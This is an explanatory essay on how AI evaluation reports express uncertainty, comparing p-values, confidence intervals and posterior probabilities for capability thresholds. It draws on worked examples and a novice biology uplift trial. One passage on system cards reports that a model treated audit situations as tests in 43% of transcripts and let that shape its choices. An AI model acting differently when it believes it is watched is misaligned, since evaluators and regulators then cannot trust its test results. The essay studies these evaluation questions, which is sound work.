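# Posterior Probabilities or Confidence Intervals and P-Values in AI Evaluation Reports

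## What an evaluation report claims and who acts on it

An AI evaluation report describes how a model performed on a set of tests, and readers use the results to judge whether the model is capable or harmful enough to call for action. Every test has a limited number of tasks, so its result is uncertain, and statisticians have two main ways of expressing that uncertainty. P-values and confidence intervals describe how a testing procedure behaves over many repetitions. A posterior probability is the probability that a claim about the model is true, given the test results and an assumption about what was plausible beforehand. Statisticians have argued over the two for about a century. The argument matters for AI because many readers of evaluation reports are not statisticians, and some must decide whether a company may release a model.

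### Benchmarks, safety evaluations and the true rate

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a well-known example in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023). Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) covers 57 tasks from mathematics to law and yields a single number, the share of questions a model answers correctly. Many newer tests evaluate agents, which are models that take many steps and use tools, and these tests need more careful scoring. In an example from Anthropic's engineering guidance, a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database.

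Evaluators use the term "safety evaluation" differently. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), a set of recommendations, reserves it for tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Such a test might include a user who asks outright for harmful instructions, or one who innocently asks about the right dose of a drug, where a bad answer could do damage. Other evaluators also include tests of dangerous capabilities, such as skill in biology that a weapon-maker could exploit. The difference hardly matters for the statistics, because in the simplest case of either kind the evaluator ends up with a count of successes or failures out of a number of attempts.

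A decision-maker wants to know the model's true rate rather than the count. The true rate is the success or failure rate the model would show over unlimited tasks of the kind tested. Suppose a model's true rate is 50% and evaluators give it 40 independent tasks. It will solve 20 on average, but chance will vary the result, and in about 96 of every 100 such tests the model will solve between 14 and 26, an observed rate of 35% to 65%. With 400 tasks, the same share of results would fall between 45% and 55%. More tasks would always help, but good ones are slow to make. The Bias Benchmark for QA, a test of social bias, took its developers about two person-years to build, according to Anthropic.

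A true rate also depends on the set-up in which the model is tested. Changing the answer labels in MMLU from (A) to (1) can shift accuracy by about 5%. The shifts can be much larger in agent tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a tenfold increase in the amount of text the model could process improved performance by up to 59%. A true rate is therefore always the rate under stated conditions, and someone has to argue separately that those conditions are the relevant ones.

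### Thresholds and readers

A threshold is a level of capability or harm, fixed beforehand, at which a developer or regulator is meant to act. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks first released in September 2023, is one source of thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. To test a model against a threshold, someone has to translate the threshold into a score. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends setting the level with a safety buffer, partly in case the company has not brought out the model's full ability, and partly to give months of warning before the model reaches the level that matters.

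Company leaders are the first readers of an evaluation report. According to Anthropic, safety evaluations inform whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards ship with it, and what the next round of safety training should address. Buyers read the scores too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) notes that coding benchmarks, where a few percentage points often separate the top models, increasingly inform decisions about which models to deploy.

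The audience outside the industry is growing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also calls for public assessments that try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Apollo's chief executive has spoken about misaligned AI in the US Senate. Journalists pass on the findings, along with doubts about the state of the science, as Huo (2026) did for NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Regulators and ministers get the same documents, often with less preparation than their writers would like. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, starts from the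 observation that many policymakers are unclear about how AI evaluations work.

### Two meanings of probability

Frequentists define a probability as a long-run frequency. A 50% probability of heads means that the share of heads would settle at one half if the coin were tossed forever. On this view, probability applies only to things that can repeat. A model's true rate is unknown but fixed rather than random, so frequentists don't assign a probability to the claim that it exceeds 50%. They can assign probabilities to test results and to the success of procedures. Ronald Fisher, who made significance tests a routine tool of science in the 1920s, and Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, built the standard methods on this view, but they disagreed bitterly with each other. Fisher took a p-value as a measure of the evidence that a single experiment supplies against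 a hypothesis. Neyman, working with Egon Pearson, treated a test as a rule for acting and judged it by how often it would lead to error over repeated use. Fisher criticized the notion of repeated sampling from the same population. Textbooks later blended the two accounts, which is one reason two well-trained statisticians may explain the same p-value differently.

On the other view, a probability is a degree of belief, and it applies to anything a person can be unsure about, including a fixed number. Someone who has seen the test results may be 94% confident that a model's true rate is below 50%, and this counts as a probability even though nobody can repeat the situation to count how often it holds. People who hold this view call themselves Bayesians, after Thomas Bayes, the eighteenth-century clergyman whose theorem gives the rule for revising such beliefs when data arrive. They disagree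 about which beliefs to start from. Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist, wanted probability to express the belief that is reasonable on given information, and looked for starting assumptions that everyone could share. Leonard Savage held that probabilities are personal, so two rational people may start from different beliefs as long as each is consistent. Dennis Lindley, who did much to spread Savage's approach in Britain, argued that probability is the only satisfactory way to express uncertainty of any kind.

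Bayesians and frequentists accept the same mathematics of probability. They disagree about what a probability can refer to, and therefore about whether "the probability that this model has crossed the threshold" is meaningful.

### One test result, three reports

Suppose a government framework requires a developer to add safeguards if a model's true success rate on a class of dangerous tasks reaches 50%. Evaluators run 40 tasks and the model solves 15, an observed rate of 37.5%. They could report the uncertainty as a posterior probability, a confidence interval or a p-value.

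| What the evaluators report | What it means |
|---|---|
| A one-sided p-value of about 0.077 against the hypothesis that the model has reached the threshold | If the true rate were exactly 50%, the model would solve 15 or fewer of 40 tasks in about 7.7% of such tests |
| A 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 53% | The evaluators used a procedure that produces a range containing the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests |
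| A posterior probability of about 6% that the true rate exceeds 50% | Someone who thought every true rate from 0% to 100% equally likely before the test should now give a 6% probability to rates above 50% |

All three come from the same 15 successes, yet a minister could easily make different decisions based on them. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. An adviser who follows this convention will tell the minister that 0.077 is not significant, meaning that the test has not ruled out the threshold. A minister in a hurry may hear "no significant risk", which is close to the opposite. The minister may instead misread 0.077 as a 7.7% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, though that error is fairly harmless in this case.

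Because the interval includes 50%, the minister may conclude that the question is open and order the safeguards. Another minister might notice that nearly all of the interval lies below 50% and approve the model without them. Neither can tell from the two endpoints how much confidence to place in the values between 50% and 53%.

The posterior probability gives the minister a direct answer, about one chance in seventeen that the model is over the threshold. Whether that risk is tolerable depends on what happens if the model is over, which is a question ministers are used to. But the posterior also depends on a prior, the assumption about plausible true rates before the test. The flat prior in this example gives even odds, before any data, that the model is over the threshold. An expert who had watched similar models solve most such tasks would start with a different prior and get a figure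 higher than 6%. The p-value would still be 0.077, so the two numbers are not interchangeable, even though they are close in this example.

### What developers publish now

Companies usually publish a system card, a long document of test results, with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers capabilities, safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty and alignment. Some of the results in such documents are plain rates. The card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, reports that in 43% of automated audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that it is hard to tell even what the 43% means. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August document, cites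 scores of 54.8%, 50.3% and 62.8% for three models on a test of how well they could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. To judge whether the gap between 54.8% and 50.3% is more than luck, a reader needs at least the number of tasks.

Evaluation reports also give verbal judgments alongside the rates. A heading in Anthropic's August report claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and the supporting claims carry grades such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". These are degrees of belief, since no one could obtain them by counting how often the same model turns out to be misaligned over repeated trials. So at least one large developer already states conclusions as something like posterior probabilities, though in words. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, finds companies' claims about loss of control too high-level and imprecise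 for anyone to verify or disprove, and *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* objects that the companies usually don't explain why their results indicate safety.

Guidance on reporting has concentrated on what evaluators tested and how. Anthropic's November 2026 recommendations cover the design, running and reporting of safety evaluations. They begin by noting that when a developer calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests somebody built. For chemical and biological risks, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for disclosing what evaluations test, how evaluators conduct them and how the results inform decisions. OpenAI's playbook lists six things a report on an agentic system should contain: the claim, the tasks, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods (the prompts,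 tools and effort used to draw out the model's ability) and the checks on validity. The list omits statistical uncertainty, so a report could contain all six items and none of the three statements in the table above.

Guidance that addresses statistics has leaned towards frequentist methods. An earlier paper by Anthropic researchers, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors and confidence intervals, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *New Statistical Approach From Anthropic Boosts Accuracy in AI Model Evaluations*. The software presented in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) prints p-values next to 95% confidence intervals. Its developers see the appeal of Bayesian methods but note that users find priors complex to set, many of the methods need more computation, and several of their target audiences may expect frequentist output. *Confidence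 in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025), however, offers a Bayesian method for small samples as an alternative to reporting only an accuracy score or an average with its spread.

### The proposal and its premises

Under the proposal, evaluators would report the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, given the data and a stated prior, instead of p-values and confidence intervals. The argument for this has six premises.

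1. People who decide about a model need the probability that it has crossed the threshold.
2. P-values and confidence intervals do not give that probability.
3. Readers take them as if they did.
4. Evaluators can find a prior that they can defend to people who disagree with them.
5. The resulting number covers the uncertainty that matters for the decision.
6. Readers understand a posterior probability better than they understand the alternatives.

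The second premise follows from the definitions, and few statisticians of either camp would contest it. The third is a claim about psychology. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on software that detects AI-written text, describes the same habit in readers who are told that an essay is "98% AI-generated". Most will take this as the probability that an AI wrote it, although it may not be. The figure can be far from that probability. In the paper's illustration, the detector flags 95 of about 100 AI-written essays, but human-written essays are so much more common that only about 16% of the flagged essays are AI-written.

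A complaint about current practice also doesn't settle what should replace it. Someone can grant that ministers misread p-values and still think the fourth premise fails, because a developer with a product to sell will pick a prior that favours release. The fifth premise has a different problem. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, points out that spotting errors planted in a published laboratory protocol is not direct evidence that a model can help someone rescue a failed experiment. A posterior probability of 6% computed from 40 error-spotting tasks concerns the true rate on those tasks, but the minister is worried about the model's help with real experiments. The six premises also leave out how often the procedure clears a dangerous model. A regulator who rules on many models a year may care more about that than about the probability for any one model, and Neyman designed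 his methods to control that kind of error.

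## What a p-value says about a threshold

A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as far from a hypothesis, called the null hypothesis, as the data observed, if that hypothesis were true. In the running example, the null hypothesis is that the model has reached the threshold, meaning its true success rate is 50% or more. The model succeeded on 15 of 40 tasks, and lower counts would be further from the null hypothesis, so the p-value is the probability of 15 or fewer successes.

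Evaluators compute the p-value by assuming that the true rate is exactly 50%. Each task is then like the toss of a fair coin, and all 2^40 possible sequences of success and failure, about 1,100 billion, are equally likely. About 40.2 billion of them contain exactly 15 successes, 23.2 billion contain 14, 12.0 billion contain 13, and so on down to the single sequence with none. The total is 84.6 billion, or 7.7% of all sequences. The null hypothesis also covers true rates above 50%, but those make a low count rarer. At 60%, the chance of 15 or fewer successes is about 0.3%. Evaluators use 50% because that value makes the null hypothesis hardest to reject.

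### Three common misreadings

In March 2016 the American Statistical Association (ASA) published a statement on p-values for researchers and science writers who are not primarily statisticians. Many readers of AI evaluation reports are not primarily statisticians either. The ASA's executive director had recruited more than two dozen experts who disagreed with one another, and the drafting took many months. In *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, Wasserstein and Lazar write that nothing in the statement was new and that statisticians had been raising the same concerns for decades with little effect.

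The p-value of 0.077 was calculated on the assumption that the true rate is 50%, so it cannot also show how likely that assumption is. People often take a p-value for the probability that the hypothesis is true, as the minister might here. Wasserstein and Lazar describe a p-value as a statement about data in relation to a hypothetical explanation, not about the explanation itself.

Others read the p-value as the probability of error and conclude that a minister who clears the model runs a 7.7% risk of being wrong. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, a proposal for changing how scientists test hypotheses, lists this among the common misinterpretations and calls it "very wrong". An error rate describes a rule fixed in advance, such as clearing a model when its p-value is below 0.05. With 40 tasks, that means clearing a model that succeeds on 14 or fewer. A model exactly at the capability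 threshold will pass in 4.0% of tests, and a more capable one will pass less often. That 4.0% is a share of the dangerous models tested, whereas the minister wants to know what share of the cleared models are dangerous.

A p-value is also a poor guide to the size of an effect. A model that solved 1,954 of 4,000 tasks would have a p-value of about 0.075, almost the same as the model in the example, but its observed rate would be just under 49%, compared with 37.5% for the other model. A regulator who saw only the p-values could not tell a model that is probably far below the threshold from one that is very close to it.

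### Base rates and false findings

The share of cleared models that are dangerous depends on how many of the tested models are dangerous. Suppose evaluators give 1,000 models 40 tasks each, every dangerous model has a true rate of 50%, and every safe one has a true rate of 30%. With the 0.05 cut-off, the test clears 4.0% of the dangerous models and 81% of the safe ones. The 81% is the test's power, the probability of a significant result when there is a real difference of a given size.

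| Models tested | Cut-off | Dangerous models cleared | Safe models cleared | Share of cleared models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 dangerous, 500 safe | 0.05 | 20 | 404 | 5% |
| 900 dangerous, 100 safe | 0.05 | 36 | 81 | 31% |
| 900 dangerous, 100 safe with a true rate of 40% | 0.05 | 36 | 32 | 53% |
| 900 dangerous, 100 safe | 0.005 | 3 | 44 | 6% |

In every row with a cut-off of 0.05, each clearance is significant at the 5% level. But nearly a third of the clearances are mistakes when safe models are rare, and more than half are when the safe models are also close to the threshold. Clearances that only just pass are mistaken more often than the average. In the first row, where half the models are safe, about 17% of the models that solve exactly 14 tasks are dangerous, although their p-value is 0.040.

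The last row shows the effect of a reform that 72 researchers might argue about for an afternoon without agreeing.

In 2018, Daniel Benjamin and 71 co-authors proposed lowering the usual cut-off for claims of new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. They estimated that findings that met the stricter standard would be about twice as likely to replicate. Critics replied that the new cut-off was as arbitrary as the old one and that researchers would need larger studies or would miss more real effects. In the table, the stricter cut-off reduces the share of mistaken clearances from 31% to 6%, but it also reduces the number of safe models cleared from 81 to 44 out of 100.

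Others wanted to abolish cut-offs. In 2019 Wasserstein and two co-authors wrote an editorial urging researchers to stop using the term "statistically significant". The president of the American Statistical Association (ASA), worried that readers would take this for official policy, convened a task force. *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* (2021) argued that p-values should not be abandoned, and advised anyone who needs a cut-off to set it by considering the consequences of wrong decisions. Matthews (2026), who has covered the controversy for 30 years, finds only gradual change a decade after the 2016 statement, with the 0.005 proposal by far the most widely cited of the recent remedies. The dispute matters less to a regulator than it may seem, because neither the 2016 statement nor the task force supports deciding policy by whether a p-value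 falls below 0.05.

### One-sided questions and point hypotheses

The table assumes that every dangerous model has a true rate of exactly 50%, which is unfavorable to the p-value because a dangerous model is hardest to tell from a safe one at that rate. If the true rates of the 1,000 models were instead spread evenly from 0% to 100%, fewer than one in 250 cleared models would be over the threshold. How much a p-value can differ from a posterior probability therefore depends on whether the true values are concentrated at a single point.

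Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, studied hypotheses that name one exact value, such as "this change to the model has no effect". They gave that value a prior probability of 50% and spread the other 50% over the alternatives. If the p-value is 0.05, the posterior probability that the hypothesis is true is at least 30% for any such prior that treats both directions alike and does not favour larger effects over smaller ones. With one standard choice of prior, the same p-value gives a posterior of 52% after 50 observations and 82% after 1,000. Both are higher than the prior probability of 50%, so a result that most researchers would report as evidence of an effect can be evidence against one.

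The figure rises with the number of observations because the p-value depends on the result's distance from zero in standard errors, and standard errors shrink as data accumulate. After 1,000 observations, a result two standard errors from zero is a very small effect. A real effect that could be anywhere in a wide range would seldom land so close to zero. Berger and Sellke also blame the fact that a p-value counts more extreme results that did not occur along with the observed one. They quote Jeffreys's complaint that this amounts to rejecting a hypothesis because "it has not predicted something that has not happened".

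Casella and Berger (1987), in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*, studied the other case, in which the question is which side of a line the true value lies on. (This is Roger Berger, not the James Berger who wrote with Sellke.) They considered priors that are symmetric about the line and have a single peak there. For measurements with well-behaved symmetric errors, the lowest posterior probability of the null hypothesis across these priors equals the one-sided p-value. The posterior approaches that minimum as the prior becomes flatter. Stephens (2023), in *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers*, likewise describes the one-sided p-value as the posterior probability, under a diffuse prior, that the true effect has the opposite sign from the observed one.

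The running example, with a p-value of 0.077 and a posterior of 0.059 under a flat prior, roughly fits this result. The two numbers differ because successes come in whole numbers. At a true rate of 50%, the probability of exactly 15 successes is 0.037. The p-value includes all of that probability, while the posterior in this example includes only half. The numbers are close enough that misreading 0.077 as the posterior probability does little harm here.

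Threshold questions are nearly always one-sided. A framework that requires safeguards at 50% treats 51% and 80% alike, and nobody has a special reason to think the true rate is exactly 50%. Casella and Roger Berger thought most experiments were like this, since few experimenters want to conclude merely that "there is a difference". James Berger later agreed that p-values and posterior probabilities conflict mainly for precise hypotheses, and that they would often be similar for one-sided ones.

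That weakens the case against p-values in threshold reports, but only for a reader with no strong prior view. For the expert who had watched similar models solve most such tasks, 0.077 may be far too low as a probability. Evaluation reports also test point hypotheses, such as that a safeguard has no effect or that access to a model gives novices no help. According to *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*, Jeffreys accepted the one-sided tail as the probability of a wrong sign only if there was no question whether the difference was zero. A reader used to treating p-values as probabilities in threshold results will therefore be misled by the p-values for these hypotheses.

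### Why a non-significant result does not show safety

The p-value of 0.077 comes from a test whose null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous. Researchers more often start by assuming there is no effect. An evaluator who did this would make "the true rate is no more than 50%" the null hypothesis and raise the alarm only after 26 or more successes. That test would fail to flag a model with a true rate of 60%, well over the threshold, 68% of the time. The evaluators would then truthfully report that they found no significant evidence of danger.

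A weak test makes it easier to report that a model is not significantly above a threshold. If the threshold is a 50% success rate, even a model that solves all four tasks in a four-task test has a p-value of 0.0625, which is not significant at the 5% level. This gives developers an incentive to test less. Making "unsafe" the null hypothesis reverses the incentive, because four tasks are then too few to clear any model, and a developer who wants clearance has to run more.

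Another remedy is to plan the test's power around the smallest effect that would matter. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) apply this to uplift, the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. They argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so they recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that would raise a safety concern, such as a fivefold uplift. In the 50% example, a test would need roughly 270 tasks instead of 40 to have 95% power to detect a true rate of 60%.

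For non-significant results, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which evaluators must show that an effect is small. Evaluators first set bounds within which a difference would not matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the true difference is at or above the upper bound and one against the hypothesis that it is at or below the lower bound. They may claim equivalence only if they reject both hypotheses. For safety, usually only the harmful direction matters, so one of the two tests is enough.

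Suppose an old model gives a harmful answer to 10 of 200 requests and its successor to 14 of 200. The ordinary two-sided p-value is about 0.40, and a developer could report no significant difference. But if a regulator had decided beforehand that a rise of five percentage points would be unacceptable, the p-value against a rise of at least that size would be about 0.10, so the data do not establish that the new model is acceptably close to the old one. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this test requires someone to state how much harm is too much.

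### The laboratory-novice trial

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring biology experts on written tests. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That summer, Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial to test whether novices could use AI help to do laboratory work. The 94% figure comes from a co-author's account of the trial, published by METR (2026).

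*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked with harmless materials for eight weeks on tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completion of three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

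Only nine people completed all three, five with the internet alone (6.6%) and four with AI (5.2%). The one-sided p-value was 0.759, which means that if AI access made no difference, at least four of the nine would be in the AI group about 76% of the time by chance. This does not mean there is a 76% chance that AI is no help.

The trial had little power to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. At the rates they observed, they estimated about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completion. The cell culture results also show how much a conclusion can depend on a cut-off. Among all participants, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, with a p-value of 0.059. Among only those who attended nearly all the sessions, the p-value was 0.025. With a threshold of 0.05, the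 same task could be reported as showing either "no significant effect" or a "significant effect", depending on which participants were counted.

Because so few people finished, the team afterwards fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks in the study, including pipetting and RNA measurement. The model used results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. It estimated an uplift of 1.32 for the core sequence, with a 77.8% probability that AI access helped. For a typical task of this kind, it estimated an uplift of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of a benefit.

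Most of the contrast between 0.759 and 77.8% comes from the data each calculation used, rather than from a difference between schools of statistics. Using only the nine completions, with flat priors on the two completion rates, gives about a 37% probability that AI access helped. Pooling the other tasks, where the AI group mostly did better, accounts for most of the rise to 77.8%. Whether to trust the higher figure depends on whether success at cell culture helps predict success at the whole sequence. The team also chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason for some caution.

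A policymaker with a threshold needs to know whether AI helps novices enough to matter. "No significant difference" and "85.5% probability of a benefit" are both results about whether it helps at all. A policymaker may nevertheless conclude from the first that the models are safe in the hands of novices, or from the second that they are dangerous. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives both impressions by reporting no statistically significant advantage on the core tasks and then a "positive trend".

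The trial is more informative on that question. The 95% confidence interval for uplift on the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62. It includes a doubling but excludes the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues use as their example, so the result passes an equivalence test against that fivefold bound. A fivefold effect would have meant about 25 completions in the AI group, and there were four. If the posterior is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the published credible interval implies roughly a 13% probability that uplift on a typical task is at least twofold.

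Which of these figures should guide policy depends on how much uplift would be dangerous, which the trial was not designed to determine. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters a version of this question. They expected that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

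## What a confidence interval says, and what it does not

When a report gives a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 53% for a model's rate, the 95% is the coverage of the procedure that produced the interval, meaning the share of repeated tests in which its interval contains the true rate. A minister who reads the report will probably conclude instead that there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies between 24% and 53%. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, finds that readers with far more training make the same mistake.

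### Neyman's construction

Neyman wanted a method of estimation that did not need a prior. In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation Based on the Classical Theory of Probability* (1937), he argued that the quantities statisticians estimate are generally fixed constants, and that even when they vary at random, their distribution is usually unknown. He therefore applied probability to the limits of the interval, which depend on the data and so are unknown until the data are collected. The statistician chooses formulas for the lower and upper limits so that they will enclose the true value with a fixed probability, such as 99%, whatever that value is.

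The statistician then runs the experiment, calculates the limits, and states that the true value lies between them. Anyone who always does this will be right about 99% of the time, even if the problems are unrelated. Neyman imagined a statistician with a thousand different problems, and a regulator who receives reports on many models and kinds of task is in much the same position.

Once the data have been collected, the limits are as fixed as the true value. Neyman asked whether the true value then lies between them with the stated probability, and replied that the answer is "obviously in the negative". He compared the statistician to the owner of a casino. However gamblers bet, the bank has the same chance of winning each game, but once the roulette ball has stopped, its position does not help the owner guess how they bet. Likewise, the statistician can know how often the method's intervals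 will contain the true value without knowing whether a particular interval does.

### The interval for 15 successes in 40

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, is one of several formulas for the interval around a success rate. The evaluator tests every possible true rate against the data. For each candidate rate, the evaluator calculates the standard error, which measures how much the observed rate would vary by chance over 40 tasks. The candidate stays in the interval if the observed 37.5% is within 1.96 standard errors of it, because about 95% of a bell curve lies within that distance of the centre. If the true rate were 50%, the standard error would be 7.9 percentage points and the observed rate would be 1.6 standard errors away, so 50% is in the interval. If the true rate were 55%, the observed rate would be 2.2 standard errors away, so 55% is excluded.

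Solving for the two rates that are exactly 1.96 standard errors away gives the formula, in which p is the observed rate, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96:

limits = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 15 successes in 40 tasks, this is (0.423 ± 0.158) / 1.096, or 24.2% to 53.0%.

If the true rate is 50%, the Wilson interval contains it whenever the model solves between 14 and 26 of 40 tasks, which happens in about 96% of tests. If the true rate is 30%, the interval contains it when the model solves between 7 and 17, which happens in about 94%. Successes come in whole numbers, so no simple formula gives exactly 95% coverage at every rate. Coverage can be noticeably lower for rare events. If a model fails on 0.4% of requests and evaluators try 40, the Wilson interval contains the true rate only about 85% of the time, because a single failure pushes the lower limit just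 above 0.4%.

A simpler formula, the normal approximation, calculates the standard error from the observed rate and extends the interval 1.96 standard errors in each direction. It gives 22.5% to 52.5% here, so the choice of formula hardly matters for this result. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate but is wider, at about 23% to 54%.

### The lost submarine

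An interval procedure can have perfect coverage and still produce individual intervals that nobody should believe. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with an old example about a lost submarine, which is 10 metres long and has a rescue hatch in the middle. Two bubbles rise to the surface from random points along its length, and the rescuers must use them to guess where the hatch is.

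The stretch between the two bubbles is a valid 50% confidence interval. Each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so half the time they come from opposite sides and the hatch is between them. But that 50% is an average over all the possible distances between the bubbles, and the rescuers can see the actual distance. If the bubbles are 9 metres apart, they must have come from opposite ends of the submarine, so the hatch is certainly between them. If they are only half a metre apart, the hatch could be anywhere in a stretch of 9.5 metres, and only about 5% of such intervals contain it.

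By Neyman's standard, the best procedure is the one that includes wrong values least often. In this example, that procedure gives the interval from 1 to 1.5 metres both when the bubbles are at 1 and 1.5 metres and when they are at −3.5 and 6 metres. The probability that the hatch is inside the interval is about 5% in the first case and 100% in the second. A reader who saw only the interval could not tell which case it came from.

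Morey and colleagues also describe a deliberately silly procedure. If the first bubble is to the right of the second, the interval is the whole ocean. Otherwise, it is the single point under the middle of the rescue boat. This procedure also has 50% coverage, although the whole ocean is certain to contain the hatch and the single point is practically certain to miss it.

A Bayesian who starts by considering every location equally likely would take the middle half of the locations consistent with the bubbles. That interval contains the hatch half the time, whatever the distance between the bubbles. It is also a valid 50% confidence interval, but a poor one by Neyman's standard because it includes wrong locations more often than the best procedure does.

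The submarine example is contrived, but the same problem occurs with an interval that some psychologists use to estimate how much of the variation in a result comes from differences between groups. In a hypothetical experiment with three groups of ten people and very similar group averages, the 68% interval runs from 0 to 0.01. If the averages are slightly more alike, the interval is empty. Neither the narrow interval nor the empty one means that the experiment measured anything precisely.

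Something similar can happen when a regulator acts only on certain intervals. Suppose, as before, that evaluators give 40 tasks each to 900 dangerous models with a true rate of 50% and 100 safe models with a true rate of 30%. About 96% of all the Wilson intervals contain the model's true rate. But a regulator who clears models only when the whole interval is below 50% clears about 87 of them. About 20 of those 87 intervals miss the true rate, most of them for dangerous models, so coverage among the cleared models is about 78%.

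### Three defences of the interval

One reply is that statisticians can choose procedures that avoid cases like the submarine. Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, ask when someone may attach the confidence level to the observed interval. They treat the level as a betting price and ask whether an opponent could make a guaranteed profit from it. Anyone who offered even odds on the stretch between the bubbles would lose to an opponent who bet on it when the bubbles were far apart and against it when they were close. They argue that the opponent needs information that was not used to construct the interval, and that no such information remains when confidence is based on the full likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each possible true value.

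Morey and colleagues answer that anyone who chooses procedures for their good Bayesian behaviour might as well use Bayesian methods and state the prior. In the running example, the two sides would publish nearly the same figures, because a flat prior and 15 successes in 40 tasks give a 95% credible interval of about 24% to 53%, which matches the Wilson interval. If a flat prior is reasonable, a minister who thinks the Wilson interval has a 95% probability of containing the true success rate will not be far wrong. But a flat prior was not reasonable for the 900 dangerous and 100 safe models, and a better formula would not have fixed that.

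The second defence gives up attaching a probability to the interval. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) describes a 95% interval as the range of values more compatible with the data than those outside it, provided the assumptions behind the calculation are correct. A value counts as compatible if its p-value is above 0.05, so the interval summarises many tests. This reading follows directly from how the Wilson interval works. It also discourages readers from treating the endpoints as sharp cutoffs, since a true rate of 52.9% is barely more compatible with 15 successes than one of 53.1%.

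Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, proposes a third reading, based on how severely a test has probed a claim. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and would very probably have agreed with it less if it were false. Mayo's *Duality* (2014) presents one-sided confidence limits as a route to this idea. In the running example, the severity of the test of the claim that the true rate is below 50% is the probability that a model with a true rate of exactly 50% would have solved more than 15 tasks, which is about 92%.

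| Candidate true rate | Compatibility with 15 successes in 40 (two-sided p-value) | Severity of the test of the claim that the true rate is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 45% | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| 55% | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| 60% | 0.004 | 0.997 |

The p-values in the table use Wilson's approximation and count differences in both directions, so the figure for 50% differs from the one-sided test's 0.077. The severity column suits a threshold question better, because it shows how well the test supports each claim that the model is below a given level. It also gives the minister more information than the interval's two endpoints do. The test supports "below 55%" quite well and "below 45%" much less well.

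*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that severity does not converge as the sample grows unless the standard for passing also changes with sample size. For instance, if a model's true rate were exactly 50%, the claim that it is below 50% would reach a severity of 0.95 in about 5% of tests, however many tasks the evaluators used. A severity of 0.92 is also not the probability that the model is safe, and neither is a p-value. Mayo accepts this, and has written that confidence intervals cannot legitimately measure the probability of an unknown value.

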